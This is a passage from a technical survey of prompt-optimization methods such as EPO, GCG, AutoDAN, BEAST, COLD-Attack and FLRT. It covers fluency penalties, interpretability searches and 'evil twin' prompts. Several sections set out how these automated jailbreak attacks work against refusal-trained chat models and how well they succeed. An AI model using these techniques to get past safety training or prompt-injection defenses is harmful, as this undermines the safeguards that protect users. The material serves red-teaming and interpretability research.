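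They ran EPO twice for each of the tokens "dog", "AI" and "grand". The table below shows five of the seven prompts on the published frontier for "grand". The cross-entropy is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, and the last three columns give the penalized score at three values of the weight λ. For example, the score for the middle row at λ = 1 is 4.23 − 5.35 = −1.12. The highest score for each weight is in bold.

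| Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.22 | 46.88 | 3.85 | −2.60 | −6.07 | **−40.70** |
| 3.48 | 115.13 | 4.75 | 3.01 | −1.27 | −43.98 |
| 4.23 | 210.94 | 5.35 | 3.69 | **−1.12** | −49.29 |
| 4.50 | 411.39 | 6.02 | 3.90 | −1.52 | −55.70 |
| 4.87 | 1,481.46 | 7.30 | **4.14** | −2.43 | −68.14 |

At λ = 0.1 the last prompt scores best, since its extra cross-entropy is penalized very little. At λ = 1 the third prompt scores best. At λ = 10 the first prompt scores best, although it fails at the task because "grand" is only about a ninth as likely as the model's most likely token.

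The choice moves from one prompt to the next at a weight equal to the strength gained divided by the cross-entropy added. Going from the first prompt to the second gains 5.70 in logit difference for 0.90 nats, or 6.3 per nat, so the second prompt scores higher than the first at any weight below 6.3. The next step gains 1.2 per nat, and the last two gain 0.4 and 0.3. Each of the five prompts is the best choice for at least one of EPO's eight weights.

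These diminishing returns suggest stopping at the second prompt. It ends "Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", which seems to lead toward "grand opening", and it makes "grand" about 32 times as likely as the next most likely token. Its cross-entropy is within one standard deviation of the average for the Pile. The final step on the frontier raises cross-entropy by another 1.3 nats but multiplies the target's advantage by less than 1.5. The frontiers for "dog" and "AI" have a similar shape. On all three frontiers, the target first becomes the most likely token at a cross-entropy between 4.5 and 4.9 nats.

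A weighted objective can miss prompts on the Pareto frontier. Suppose the search for "grand" found a prompt with a logit difference of 3.7 at 5.1 nats. It would be stronger than the second prompt in the table and more fluent than the third, so it would be Pareto-optimal. But at every weight, either the second or the third prompt scores higher, so EPO would never select it. The loss is usually small because a nearby prompt offers a similar and more efficient compromise, but it would matter to someone who needed the strongest prompt below a strict cross-entropy limit.

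### How reliable the frontier is

The frontier from one run contains only the prompts that run found. The 60 runs on Pythia's "example" neuron varied widely in their highest activation overall, and also in their highest activation on fluent text. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6 across runs, so some runs found essentially no fluent prompt that activated the neuron. When Thompson and colleagues followed one run over time, much of the late progress was at low cross-entropy. Stopping a search early may therefore reduce fluency more than it reduces maximum activation.

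A penalty can also create new local optima. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one produces a non-word, which sharply raises the cross-entropy and may not raise the activation. Replacing both tokens might improve both the cross-entropy and the activation, but EPO changes only one token at a time. Graham and colleagues identified the same problem, so they have a second language model rewrite several tokens at once.

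Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty helps a search avoid poor solutions. They added penalties with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 to GCG and ran it on the same 50 mostly difficult latents they had used to test starting prompts. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set. Some drop is expected, because a penalized search will sometimes trade activation for fluency. But if the penalty had freed many searches from poor solutions, activations should have risen at some weights, and they did not.

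Their own method, ADAPT, therefore applies little penalty at first. The weight at iteration *t* is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\mathrm{mid}})}}$$

ADAPT increases the weight of the fluency penalty along an S-shaped curve, which reaches half its maximum at iteration *t*_mid and rises faster if *s* is larger. The user can also set a cross-entropy threshold so that the penalty applies only to the excess above it. Making text more predictable then doesn't improve the objective once the text is below the threshold, which should make the search less likely to repeat words. In the ADAPT experiments, the maximum weight was 3 and the main search lasted 25 iterations. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents, but it also starts from a beam search and uses an additional kind of token swap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

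In the same comparison, plain GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of latents. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to EPO's selection from a shared pool, which quickly fills the population with slight variations of one prompt. The "grand" frontier fits this explanation, since all four prompts that succeed end in "Kona, speaks during its". GCG optimized six prompts independently, and only the best one counted. The comparison also ignored fluency, which EPO optimizes along with activation.

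Graham and colleagues found the reverse. Counting only text between 3 and 9 nats, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents. Most of GCG's prompts fell outside that range, but even without the restriction, EPO's average activation was 3.33 times the highest in the corpus, compared with 2.18 times for GCG. Their version of GCG used only one prompt, while EPO used a population of eight. The two results are compatible if the number of prompts matters more than the penalty. A researcher who wants only the highest activation would probably do better using the same computation for independent runs of GCG.

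Thompson and colleagues also tested how a fluency constraint affects EPO when the target is an arbitrary direction in activation space. They drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and compared EPO's prompts with passages found by scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts aligned with the directions more strongly than any corpus passage. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 nats, the corpus passages aligned slightly more strongly. Random directions may not represent anything the model uses, however. For the "example" neuron, EPO's prompts still beat the corpus by 1 to 1.5 units of activation at a cross-entropy of 4 nats.

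### Using the penalty to steer a model

Researchers have since used the same objective to change a model's behavior. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) looked for short prompts that reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They averaged the model's activations over sycophantic examples and over examples without the trait, and took the difference as a "persona direction". They then used EPO to search for prompts that move the model's activations away from that direction, with 100 prompts of 8 tokens and 1,000 iterations.

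On the test questions, a model that neither favors nor avoids agreement would choose the sycophantic answer half the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 72.5% of the time with no added prompt and 49.9% with a prompt found by the search. Part of this improvement may be superficial, because the sycophantic answer is often labeled "(A)" and some of the prompts contained a stray "b". That could push the model toward the other label without changing how the user's opinion affects its answers.

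The prompts that worked best were often fragmentary, multilingual or incoherent despite the penalty. Saini and colleagues therefore treat cross-entropy as a measure of distance from the model's training text, without claiming that low values mean readable prompts. Starting the search from a natural phrase improved readability more than the penalty did. A search that began with "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" ended with "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions". This final prompt lowered the share of undesirable answers from 71.2% to 51.7%, close to the result of the search from random tokens.

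They also ran a comparison missing from the tests of predicted gradients, replacing the gradient's shortlist with random tokens but keeping the rest of the search. This version reduced Llama's sycophancy only to 68.0%, so most of the gain on this task depended on the gradient, even if its individual estimates are noisy.

### Reproducing the effect of another prompt

In most searches, nobody knows whether a prompt that is both fluent and effective exists, so a trade-off between fluency and effectiveness could be due to the target model or to a failure of the search. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) studied a task for which a natural and fully effective prompt is known to exist. They took an ordinary prompt, sampled outputs from it, and searched for a different prompt that would have the same effect. They often found a gibberish prompt, which they call an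 "evil twin", that worked much like the original.

They measured the match with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. For an original prompt *p*\* and a candidate *p*, it is

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right]$$

Here *d* is an output that the model writes in response to the original prompt. The formula takes the difference between the output's log-probability after the original prompt and after the candidate, then averages it over many outputs. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every output the same probability. Because the first term doesn't depend on the candidate, minimizing the divergence means finding the prompt that makes the sampled outputs most probable.

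One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 read 100 outputs and suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3 from the original. GCG found a garbled string in which "of stars" is about the only readable part, with a divergence of 4.4. A typical output is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. The divergence depends on the exact wording and format of whole outputs, so a person might still find the answers to GPT-4's question just as good.

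To get more readable twins, Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i \mid p) - \gamma \log P(p)$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of sampled outputs. The published version has a plus sign before γ, which would reward improbable prompts and is almost certainly a misprint. The penalty uses the total log-probability of the prompt instead of the average per token, so γ must be multiplied by the prompt's length to compare it with λ. They tried γ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0 and chose 0.05, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6 for a 12-token prompt.

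They tested the penalty on 100 instructions with the chatbot Vicuna-7B, starting GCG from prompts suggested by GPT-4. The penalized prompts were more fluent and contained fewer strange tokens, but they matched the original instructions less well. The search without the penalty found the closer match for 70% of the instructions. It also beat GPT-4's suggestions 92% of the time and GCG started from arbitrary tokens 90% of the time, compared with 81% and 69% for the penalized search.

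Each search drew its starting prompt at random from five suggestions, so results can differ just because the searches started from different prompts. In two published cases, the searches with and without the penalty started from the same suggestion. For a prompt about answering a customer's complaint, the divergence fell from 8.6 to 0.9 without the penalty and to 1.7 with it. For the prompt "I started eating healthier", it fell from 41.8 to 23.9 without the penalty and to 26.7 with it.

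Melamed and colleagues call the trade-off between readability and match "perhaps surprising", with good reason, because the original prompt is natural text with a divergence of exactly zero. Setting aside possible differences in length, a perfect search could have recovered that prompt and been both fluent and an exact match. The loss in functional match is therefore better evidence that GCG has difficulty reaching good fluent prompts than that the model responds better to gibberish. The penalty also didn't make the results properly readable. For an instruction to compare active and regular listening, the penalized search kept both phrases intact but began the prompt with a fragment that mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters.

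## Restricting which tokens the search may propose

A fluency penalty only ranks the candidates that the search has proposed. If nearly all of them are disfluent, it can do little more than favor the least disfluent ones. The search can instead propose mostly tokens to which a language model assigns high probability at that point in the text. Researchers developed the main versions of this idea as jailbreak attacks, with the same goal as GCG.

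### AutoDAN: one token at a time

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds tokens after a request, writing from left to right as a language model does. The attack needs the target model's weights, the request, and the desired opening of the reply.

1. Place a random token at the end of the text so far.
2. Give every token in the vocabulary a score: *w*₁ times the gradient's estimate of how much it would help, plus its log-probability given the preceding text. Shortlist the best 512.
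3. Run the model on all 512 to get their exact scores.
4. Draw a token at random, favoring high scores, and repeat from step 2 until the same token comes out on top twice.
5. Fix the token drawn last and move on to the next position.

For a candidate token *v* after the text *x*, with target response *y*, the exact score is

$$s(v) = w_2 \log p(y \mid x, v) + \log p(v \mid x).$$

Fluency therefore affects both the shortlist and the final choice. Its effect on the shortlist seems to matter a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues removed the log-probability from step 2 but kept it in step 3, perplexity rose above 100, because the shortlist held few readable tokens to choose from.

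Adding the two terms also makes the search less likely to choose an improbable token where the context strongly predicts another. Suppose the attack term favors token A over token B by 2 nats. If the model gives A a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.05, B's advantage in log-probability is only 0.9 nats, so A scores higher overall. After "once upon a", B might be "time", with a probability of 0.98, while A has a probability of 0.0001. B's advantage is then 9.2 nats, so "time" scores higher.

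On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN suffixes that Zhu and colleagues optimized on 25 requests succeeded on 88% of new requests, with a perplexity of 12. GCG succeeded on 96%, with a perplexity of 287,884. A version of GCG that penalized perplexity when making its final selection, but not when shortlisting candidates, succeeded on 87%, with a perplexity of 1,143. This is decent evidence for considering fluency when proposing tokens, although AutoDAN's suffixes could also grow well beyond GCG's 20-token limit. Ordinary user prompts had a median perplexity of 126, so AutoDAN's text was much more predictable than a typical prompt.

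AutoDAN did worse on Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse. With the same weight of *w*₂ = 100, AutoDAN succeeded on 11% of new requests. Raising the weight to 150 increased the success rate to 35%, but also increased perplexity from 225 to 769.

Liu and colleagues used the name AutoDAN for a different attack in the same month. Their genetic algorithm recombines and mutates whole prompts, starting from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can break Llama-2 more often with readable text, but point out that they need existing prompts to start from. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) also uses the name, but runs a beam search over jailbreak strategies, not tokens. Below, AutoDAN means Zhu and colleagues' left-to-right method.

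### BEAST: beam search without gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, an attack that uses *beam search* instead of gradients. Beam search builds text from left to right, keeping several partial texts, the "beam", instead of one. For each of the *k*₁ texts in the beam, BEAST samples *k*₂ next tokens from the target model's predictions. It runs the model on all *k*₁ × *k*₂ extended texts, keeps the *k*₁ that make the target response most likely, and repeats. It returns the best text it found at any length. The selection score has no fluency term, so all the fluency comes from sampling the model's predictions.

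A small example with made-up numbers shows what this can miss. Suppose a feature responds to bread, and the search must extend the text "The". The beam holds two texts, and each can be extended only with the model's two most likely next tokens. After "The", these are "small" (probability 0.25) and "old" (0.20), so the beam starts with "The small" and "The old".

| Text | Probability of last token | Activation | Outcome |
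|---|---|---|---|
| The small town | 0.15 | 0.2 | dropped |
| The small kitchen | 0.08 | 1.5 | kept |
| The old man | 0.20 | 0.1 | dropped |
| The old house | 0.12 | 0.4 | kept |
| The small sourdough | 0.0002 | 8.0 | never tested |

"Sourdough" activates the feature five times as strongly as "kitchen", but the program never runs the model on it. A penalized search would accept the word if it happened to test it. The cross-entropy, averaged over the two added tokens, is 1.96 nats for "small kitchen" and 4.95 for "small sourdough". With a penalty weight of λ = 1, their penalized scores are −0.46 and 3.05, and "small sourdough" scores higher at any weight below about 2.2.

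BEAST samples its proposals, so it could draw "sourdough", but with two draws the chance is only about 1 in 2,500. The word might also become likely later, for instance after "a loaf of", but the beam would first have to reach that phrase, and the word "a" does not raise the activation.

Sampling doesn't guarantee fluency either. BEAST draws *k* tokens without replacement for each text in its beam, and *k* is typically 15. After "once upon a", one of the 15 will be "time" and the other 14 must be improbable, but the search keeps whichever serves the attack best. This probably explains why Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger values of *k* made the text less readable.

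BEAST's main attraction is speed. With *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 3, it succeeded against Vicuna-7B on 66% of requests in ten seconds each. Raising both values to 15 increased the success rate to 98% and the time to 2.65 minutes. Sadasivan and colleagues counted a success if any of five replies lacked a stock refusal phrase. This is a lenient test, but human raters who read 50 of the exchanges put the rate at 96%. Filtering out prompts with higher perplexity than every original request lowered the one-minute success rate from 89% to 70%, so a fair number of BEAST's prompts were less fluent than any of those requests.

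Against Llama-2-7B, BEAST had a success rate of 9% in one minute and 12% in two. AutoDAN's rates were 0% and 4%, but it normally needs over an hour per prompt on Vicuna, so these results are weak evidence of how well it performs with enough time.

BEAST also did badly against a newer defended model, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist planted instructions. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that it scored 0% on 20 test cases. BEAST's speed has made it useful to defenders, who need many attack strings to train a model against. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), training Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 30-token BEAST strings cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to around 20%.

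### COLD-Attack: continuous text, then decoding

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, went back to the continuous mixtures of words that Poerner and colleagues had tried on small models. Each of 20 positions holds a full list of logits, one per vocabulary token, so the program can adjust all positions at once by gradient. It minimizes an *energy*, a weighted sum of terms that are low when the text has the desired properties:

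$$E(\tilde{y}) = \lambda_1 E_{\mathrm{att}} + \lambda_2 E_{\mathrm{flu}} + \lambda_3 E_{\mathrm{lex}}$$

Here ỹ stands for the logits. The first term is GCG's loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the model's next-token predictions and the distribution that the logits describe at each position, so it is low when the two agree. The third steers the text away from a list of refusal phrases. Each iteration moves the logits downhill and adds random noise ε, a procedure called Langevin dynamics:

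$$\tilde{y}^{(t+1)} = \tilde{y}^{(t)} - \eta \nabla E(\tilde{y}^{(t)}) + \varepsilon^{(t)}$$

The step size η is 0.1, and the noise starts large, to help the search out of local optima, and shrinks over 2,000 iterations.

The optimization in COLD-Attack produces a vector of logits for each position, ỹ, which must still be converted to text. Taking the token with the highest logit at each position usually gives a disfluent string, even though the energy includes a fluency term. COLD-Attack therefore decodes from left to right, and at each position it takes the language model's *k* most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest logit in ỹ. The method thus penalizes disfluency during the optimization and restricts which tokens can be proposed during decoding.

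The program optimizes logits, but the target model receives tokens, and decoding may discard whatever made the logits effective. To limit this, Guo and colleagues sharpen the logits until nearly all the weight at each position is on one token. Softer mixtures reach a lower loss, but the decoded text may not. Guo and colleagues think decoding may require a GCG-style search over actual tokens.

Guo and colleagues ran their main tests without a *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Users of their code noticed that adding one changed the results. With Llama-2's default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, success as judged by GPT-4 fell from 66% to 38%. They suspect that optimizing several terms at once leaves the attack loss too high for the attack to overcome such instructions. Raising the weight on fluency also lowered the success rate.

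Accounts of the weights differ, which is a problem given that sensitivity. Guo and colleagues list 100 for the attack term and 1 for fluency. *Claudini* (2026) describes the original COLD-Attack as using 0.1 and 1. That project studied automated discovery of attack algorithms and reran both BEAST and COLD-Attack as baselines. The two accounts may scale the terms differently, but comparing results still requires checking which version produced them.

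### The published results

The attacks' own papers report the following figures, all for target models released in 2023.

| Attack | Target model | Success rate | Perplexity | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 12 | refusal phrases |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2-7B | 35% | 769 | GPT-4 |
| BEAST, one minute | Vicuna-7B | 89% | – | refusal phrases |
| BEAST, one minute | Llama-2-7B | 9% | – | refusal phrases |
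| COLD-Attack | Vicuna-7B | 86% | 33 | GPT-4 |
| COLD-Attack | Llama-2-7B | 66% | 25 | GPT-4 |

Much of COLD-Attack's apparently large lead over AutoDAN on Llama-2 comes from differences in how the two were tested. AutoDAN's score of 35% is for suffixes optimized on one request and tried on others. COLD-Attack generated eight texts tailored to each request, and GPT-4 selected the best. When Guo and colleagues also gave AutoDAN eight suffixes per request, it reached 68% on Llama-2, slightly above COLD-Attack. AutoDAN's perplexity was 152, so COLD-Attack's text was still clearly more fluent.

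### What penalties and restricted proposals each miss

A fluency penalty doesn't exclude any tokens, so the search can still choose a rare word if it raises elicitation strength enough, as "sourdough" would have done. But the search may never propose the fluent tokens because the gradient ranks them too low, as it did with some helpful punctuation marks in Gemma.

Restricted proposals reach those tokens easily but tend to miss anything unusual. A language model would seldom propose the misspelling "exmaple", which activated Pythia's "example" neuron. A researcher who relied on beam search alone could conclude that the neuron responds only to correct spelling.

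The two approaches performed about equally well in the one direct comparison on internal features, where Cardoso and colleagues found that BEAST reached a higher activation than EPO on 50.2% of 486 latents. Their version of EPO also took some of its swaps from the model's predictions, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of penalties. It also didn't consider how fluent the prompts were.

The methods differ more in how much computation they need. A fluency penalty adds almost none when the target model is also the scoring model, because the pass that measures elicitation strength also gives the token probabilities. The number of candidates and the use of gradients have a much larger effect. The table counts the passes needed for one attack string, using the settings in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) for GCG and BEAST and the developers' own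 settings for the others.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 250 iterations of 512 candidates | 128,000 | 250 |
| AutoDAN, about 50 tokens at 4 rounds each | about 102,000 | about 200 |
| COLD-Attack, 2,000 iterations on 8 texts | at least 16,000 | at least 16,000 |
| BEAST, 40 tokens with 225 candidates each | 9,000 | 0 |

A backward pass takes more time and memory than a forward pass, and longer texts make both slower, so pass counts are only a rough guide. On Llama-2, Guo and colleagues measured 15 minutes per request for COLD-Attack, 235 for GCG and 353 for AutoDAN.

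Researchers can also combine a penalty with restricted proposals, though this can lower the success rate. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) builds on BEAST's beam search and adds a perplexity constraint. On both Llama models tested, the constraint reduced the success rate within ten attempts by more than 10 percentage points. Starting from a handwritten jailbreak template recovered much of the loss, so the difficulty may lie partly in finding fluent prompts that work, as it did in the search for "evil twins".

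### Why appending cannot repair earlier text

AutoDAN and BEAST never change a token once they have moved past it. The negative log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, and an appended token can only add to that sum. If an early token fits poorly, good continuations can lower the average per token, but the early token's contribution stays in the sum. The opening's subject is fixed too, so a text that begins with a town council can later turn to bread but will still open with the council. Keeping a beam of alternatives helps somewhat, although they may soon all descend from one good opening.

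The problem is easy to see when the search targets a latent. Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's activation at the last token of the prompt. If the latent responds to a single word, a search that only appends must add that word at every step to keep the activation high, so the prompt fills with copies of it. A better prompt might keep one copy at the end and improve the text before it. Their method, ADAPT, therefore also inserts tokens in the middle during its beam search and later swaps tokens at any position. ADAPT beat BEAST on 84% of latents, but the two methods differ in several other ways.

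*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) also draws tokens from a language model, but inserts, swaps or deletes them anywhere in the string. The audit of prompt injection defenses adapted BEAST to redraw the token at a random position in a fixed-length string. This version succeeded in 80% of the cases where ordinary BEAST had scored 0%. It also reused strings found on earlier checkpoints of the defended model, and the audit attributes the gain to this reuse.

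An ordinary language model predicts a token only from the words before it, so when it proposes a token for the middle of a text, that token may clash with what follows. Appending avoids this problem. COLD-Attack addresses it during optimization with a fluency term that can cover a fixed sentence placed after the attack text. In tests with such a sentence on Llama-2, COLD-Attack's perplexity was between 57 and 69, while AutoDAN's was between 113 and 177.

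## How optimizers exploit the fluency score

Fluency penalties and restricted proposals both use a scoring model's probabilities, so both depend on predictable text also reading naturally. FLRT, the attack by Thompson and Sklar, combines the two. Besides fluency, its objective rewards prompts that make the target model respond more like a version of itself that doesn't refuse. The search found prompts with low perplexity, but people often could not understand them.

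Some optimized prompts repeated one token or a short sequence dozens of times. Others contained strings that the target model rated as likely but that meant nothing to a human reader. One prompt with both problems had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B. Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, so a search can produce gibberish that scores as more fluent than real requests. Long prompts that started from random tokens also developed adjacent passages in different languages.

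### Why repetition is cheap

A token adds little to the cross-entropy if the preceding text makes it easy to predict, and repetition makes the next token very easy to predict. In the 2023 paper *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of the final "A" from 0.03 to almost 1, so the token's contribution fell from 3.5 nats to nearly zero. Ten repetitions made sentences much more probable in every language model tested.

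In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence up to 100 times changed its token probabilities in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, and the probabilities kept rising with further copies until they leveled off. The effect was weaker but still present for sentences made of random tokens, so a search can make gibberish more predictable just by repeating it.

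One mechanism behind this is the *induction head*, a kind of attention head. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, the head predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Copying is useful in ordinary text because names and set phrases recur. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) also points to the large amount of repetitive text in training corpora. But people rarely repeat whole sentences back to back. Xu and colleagues found such repetition in only 0.02% of their Wikipedia corpus.

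Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured how much repetition lowers perplexity. They took 2,786 passages from well-rated Wikipedia articles, appended copies of each passage's final tokens, and scored the results with GPT-2.

| Text added to each passage | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 412 |
| 9 more copies of the last token | 36 |
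| 12 more copies of the last 10 tokens | 4.84 |

A few passages with extreme scores inflate the first mean, so the typical passage's perplexity dropped less than the means in the table did. But adding three or more copies of the last ten tokens lowered the perplexity of every passage.

Because cross-entropy is an average, repetition can also hide gibberish elsewhere in a prompt. Suppose a prompt has 20 garbled tokens at 9 nats each, which gives it a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding 80 repeated tokens at 0.1 nats each lowers the mean to 1.88 nats and the perplexity to 6.6, although the garbled part hasn't changed. FLRT can add tokens as it searches, so it can easily find such prompts.

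### Nonsense and patches of language

The strings that one model rates as likely but people find senseless are harder to explain. A scoring model learns from text that people wrote, so its estimates for very unusual strings are less reliable, and some will be much too high. A normal user would almost never come across such a string, but a search tests many candidates and keeps those with the best scores, so it tends to collect strings that the scoring model overrates. In the main FLRT experiments, one run tested about 22,000 candidates.

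Optimized prompts can contain patches of different languages. Thompson and Sklar compare the growth of these patches to crystallization, because the optimizer improves fluency locally and each patch spreads from wherever it happened to form. One of their prompts had clear sections in English, French and Japanese, with a few words from other languages. They saw similar patches of different topics.

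Cross-entropy does little to discourage prompts that switch between languages, because only the tokens near each switch are surprising. After a few French words, the scoring model assigns more probability to French. If each switch added 10 nats, five switches in a 200-token prompt would raise the mean by only 0.25 nats per token. Each single-language passage is also a local optimum, because changing one word in the middle of a French passage to English makes the text less predictable.

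### Better scores and better starting points

Thompson and Sklar changed the fluency score in two ways and chose their starting text more carefully. The most direct remedy would be to have people or a capable language model judge every candidate, but they considered this too expensive.

Thompson and Sklar's first change was to average the cross-entropy over several scoring models. For attacks on Llama-2, they added Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and Pythia-410M. Suppose a nonsense string scores 2.5 nats under the target model but 7 nats under each of the other two. Its average is 5.5 nats, which is worse than that of a sentence scoring 4 nats under all three. The optimizer can now exploit the score only by finding a string that several models overrate, which Thompson and Sklar found was much less likely.

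Unlike in EPO, the scoring models don't need to share a tokenizer, because FLRT stores the prompt as ordinary text and doesn't use gradients to propose tokens. The main drawback is that the search takes longer, since every scoring model has to process every candidate.

Averaging does much less about repetition, because language models in general learn to copy. FLRT therefore has a separate repetition penalty:

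$$L_{\mathrm{rep}} = \frac{C_{\mathrm{rep}}}{M}\sum_{v}(c_v - 1)^{1.5}$$

Here *c*ᵥ is the number of times token *v* appears in the prompt, *M* is the prompt's length, and *C*_rep is the weight of the penalty. The sum is over the distinct tokens in the prompt. A token that appears once adds nothing to the penalty, and each further copy adds more than the one before.

Thompson and Sklar usually set *C*_rep to 1.8 times the weight on cross-entropy. With this setting, a swap that adds a second copy of a token must lower the prompt's total cross-entropy by 1.8 nats to offset the repetition penalty. The last column below extends their calculation to later copies.

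| Times the token appears | (*c* − 1)^1.5 | Added by the latest copy | Saving needed to break even (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 27 | 4.4 | 7.9 |

An average token in a 12-token slice of the Pile contributes 3.7 nats, so replacing it with a perfectly predictable copy saves at most 3.7 nats at that position. A second or third copy may therefore still be worthwhile, but a fourth would need to save 4.3 nats, so it usually wouldn't be unless it also made later tokens easier to predict.

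The repetition penalty is the same for common and rare words. An ordinary 200-token passage could easily contain "the" ten times, and those would be penalized as much as ten copies of "carrot". Thompson and Sklar acknowledge this problem and suggest adjusting for how common each token is. The penalty also doesn't account for meaning or word order. A list of unrelated words incurs no penalty if none of them repeats, so the search still needs the cross-entropy term to discourage gibberish.

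The remedy for patches of different languages was to avoid long random starting prompts. A search can start from an empty prompt or a single token, so that each addition has to fit a text that is still short. It can also start from something a person wrote. Thompson and Sklar's starting texts included passages from *Hamlet* and *Don Quixote*, a sorting program, and a handwritten jailbreak. The search that began from the jailbreak produced mostly English sentences, but the grammar was poor and the subject had drifted to charts.

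Thompson and Sklar also used the averaged score and the repetition penalty to search for a single prompt that would work on many requests and three target models. The resulting prompt succeeded on 88% to 90% of new requests, with perplexities between 106 and 124. It included a long, dreamlike passage that they could not explain. The two remedies removed the most obvious failures, but the prompt still didn't look like something a user would write.

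### The published comparison on Llama-2

Thompson and Sklar's best-known results come from simpler searches that optimized a separate prompt for each request. They compared FLRT with published results for other attacks on Llama-2-7B. Four of the rows are:

| Attack | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | over 100,000 |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 769 |
| COLD-Attack | 67% | 26.5 |
| FLRT | 96% | 32.9 |

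These figures are mainly of historical interest, since Llama-2 dates from 2023. The FLRT runs also did not use the averaged score or the repetition penalty, and their prompts often repeated tokens. The perplexity of 32.9 is therefore weak evidence that the prompts looked natural, because it comes from the version of FLRT that could exploit the score most freely.

The studies in these rows also used different judges. Thompson and Sklar had GPT-4o rate each reply and counted a success when the rating exceeded 0.8, while earlier studies used various methods, including checks for stock phrases. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than it did in Tan and colleagues' tests of GCG. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The average success rate was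 96.0% when they checked for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged the replies.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that even when one judge scores every attack, comparisons can mislead if the judge's error rate differs between attacks. This could easily happen when some prompts are fluent and others are not. For example, a garbled prompt may get a confused reply with no refusal phrase, which a keyword check would count as a success.

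The perplexities aren't measured in the same way either. FLRT's figure covers the whole user message, including the request, while earlier papers scored only the text that the attack added. FLRT also measures perplexity with the model under attack, so its figures of 13 on Vicuna-7B and 287 on Phi-3 reflect different scoring models as well as different sets of prompts. Such differences could explain the gap between COLD-Attack and FLRT, but the gap between GCG and the other attacks is too large for them to explain.

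### How well cross-entropy tracks human ratings

Despite these failures, cross-entropy can agree closely with human judgment. Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate 80 sentences from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The sentences had been rewritten to change how a short story would continue. GPT-4o wrote 20 of them, and three versions of EPO produced 20 each. The average human rating and negative cross-entropy had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94, so the least predictable sentences were almost always the ones that people rated lowest.

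When Graham and colleagues compare search methods, they count only text between 3 and 9 nats, or a perplexity of about 20 to 8,100. They chose this range to match human-written text and to exclude repetition.

Both choices make sense if human ratings rise as text becomes more predictable, then fall once it becomes too predictable. In a sample with little repetitive text, nearly all the variation is between garbled and normal text, so lower cross-entropy goes with better ratings. The relationship reverses only at the lowest cross-entropies, where such a sample has few texts.

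In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 people rate 100 texts with a range of probabilities under a language model. Ratings improved as log-probability increased to about −58, then got worse. In one example, a sensible continuation of a sports story had a log-probability of −74, while one that copied the story's opening had −14. If these texts had 30 tokens, like those in their main experiment, the turning point was at about 1.9 nats per token.

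Fewer than 0.5% of the model's own random samples were beyond the turning point, so someone who sampled text normally would seldom notice the problem. But an optimizer that keeps lowering the cross-entropy will move straight toward the region beyond that point.

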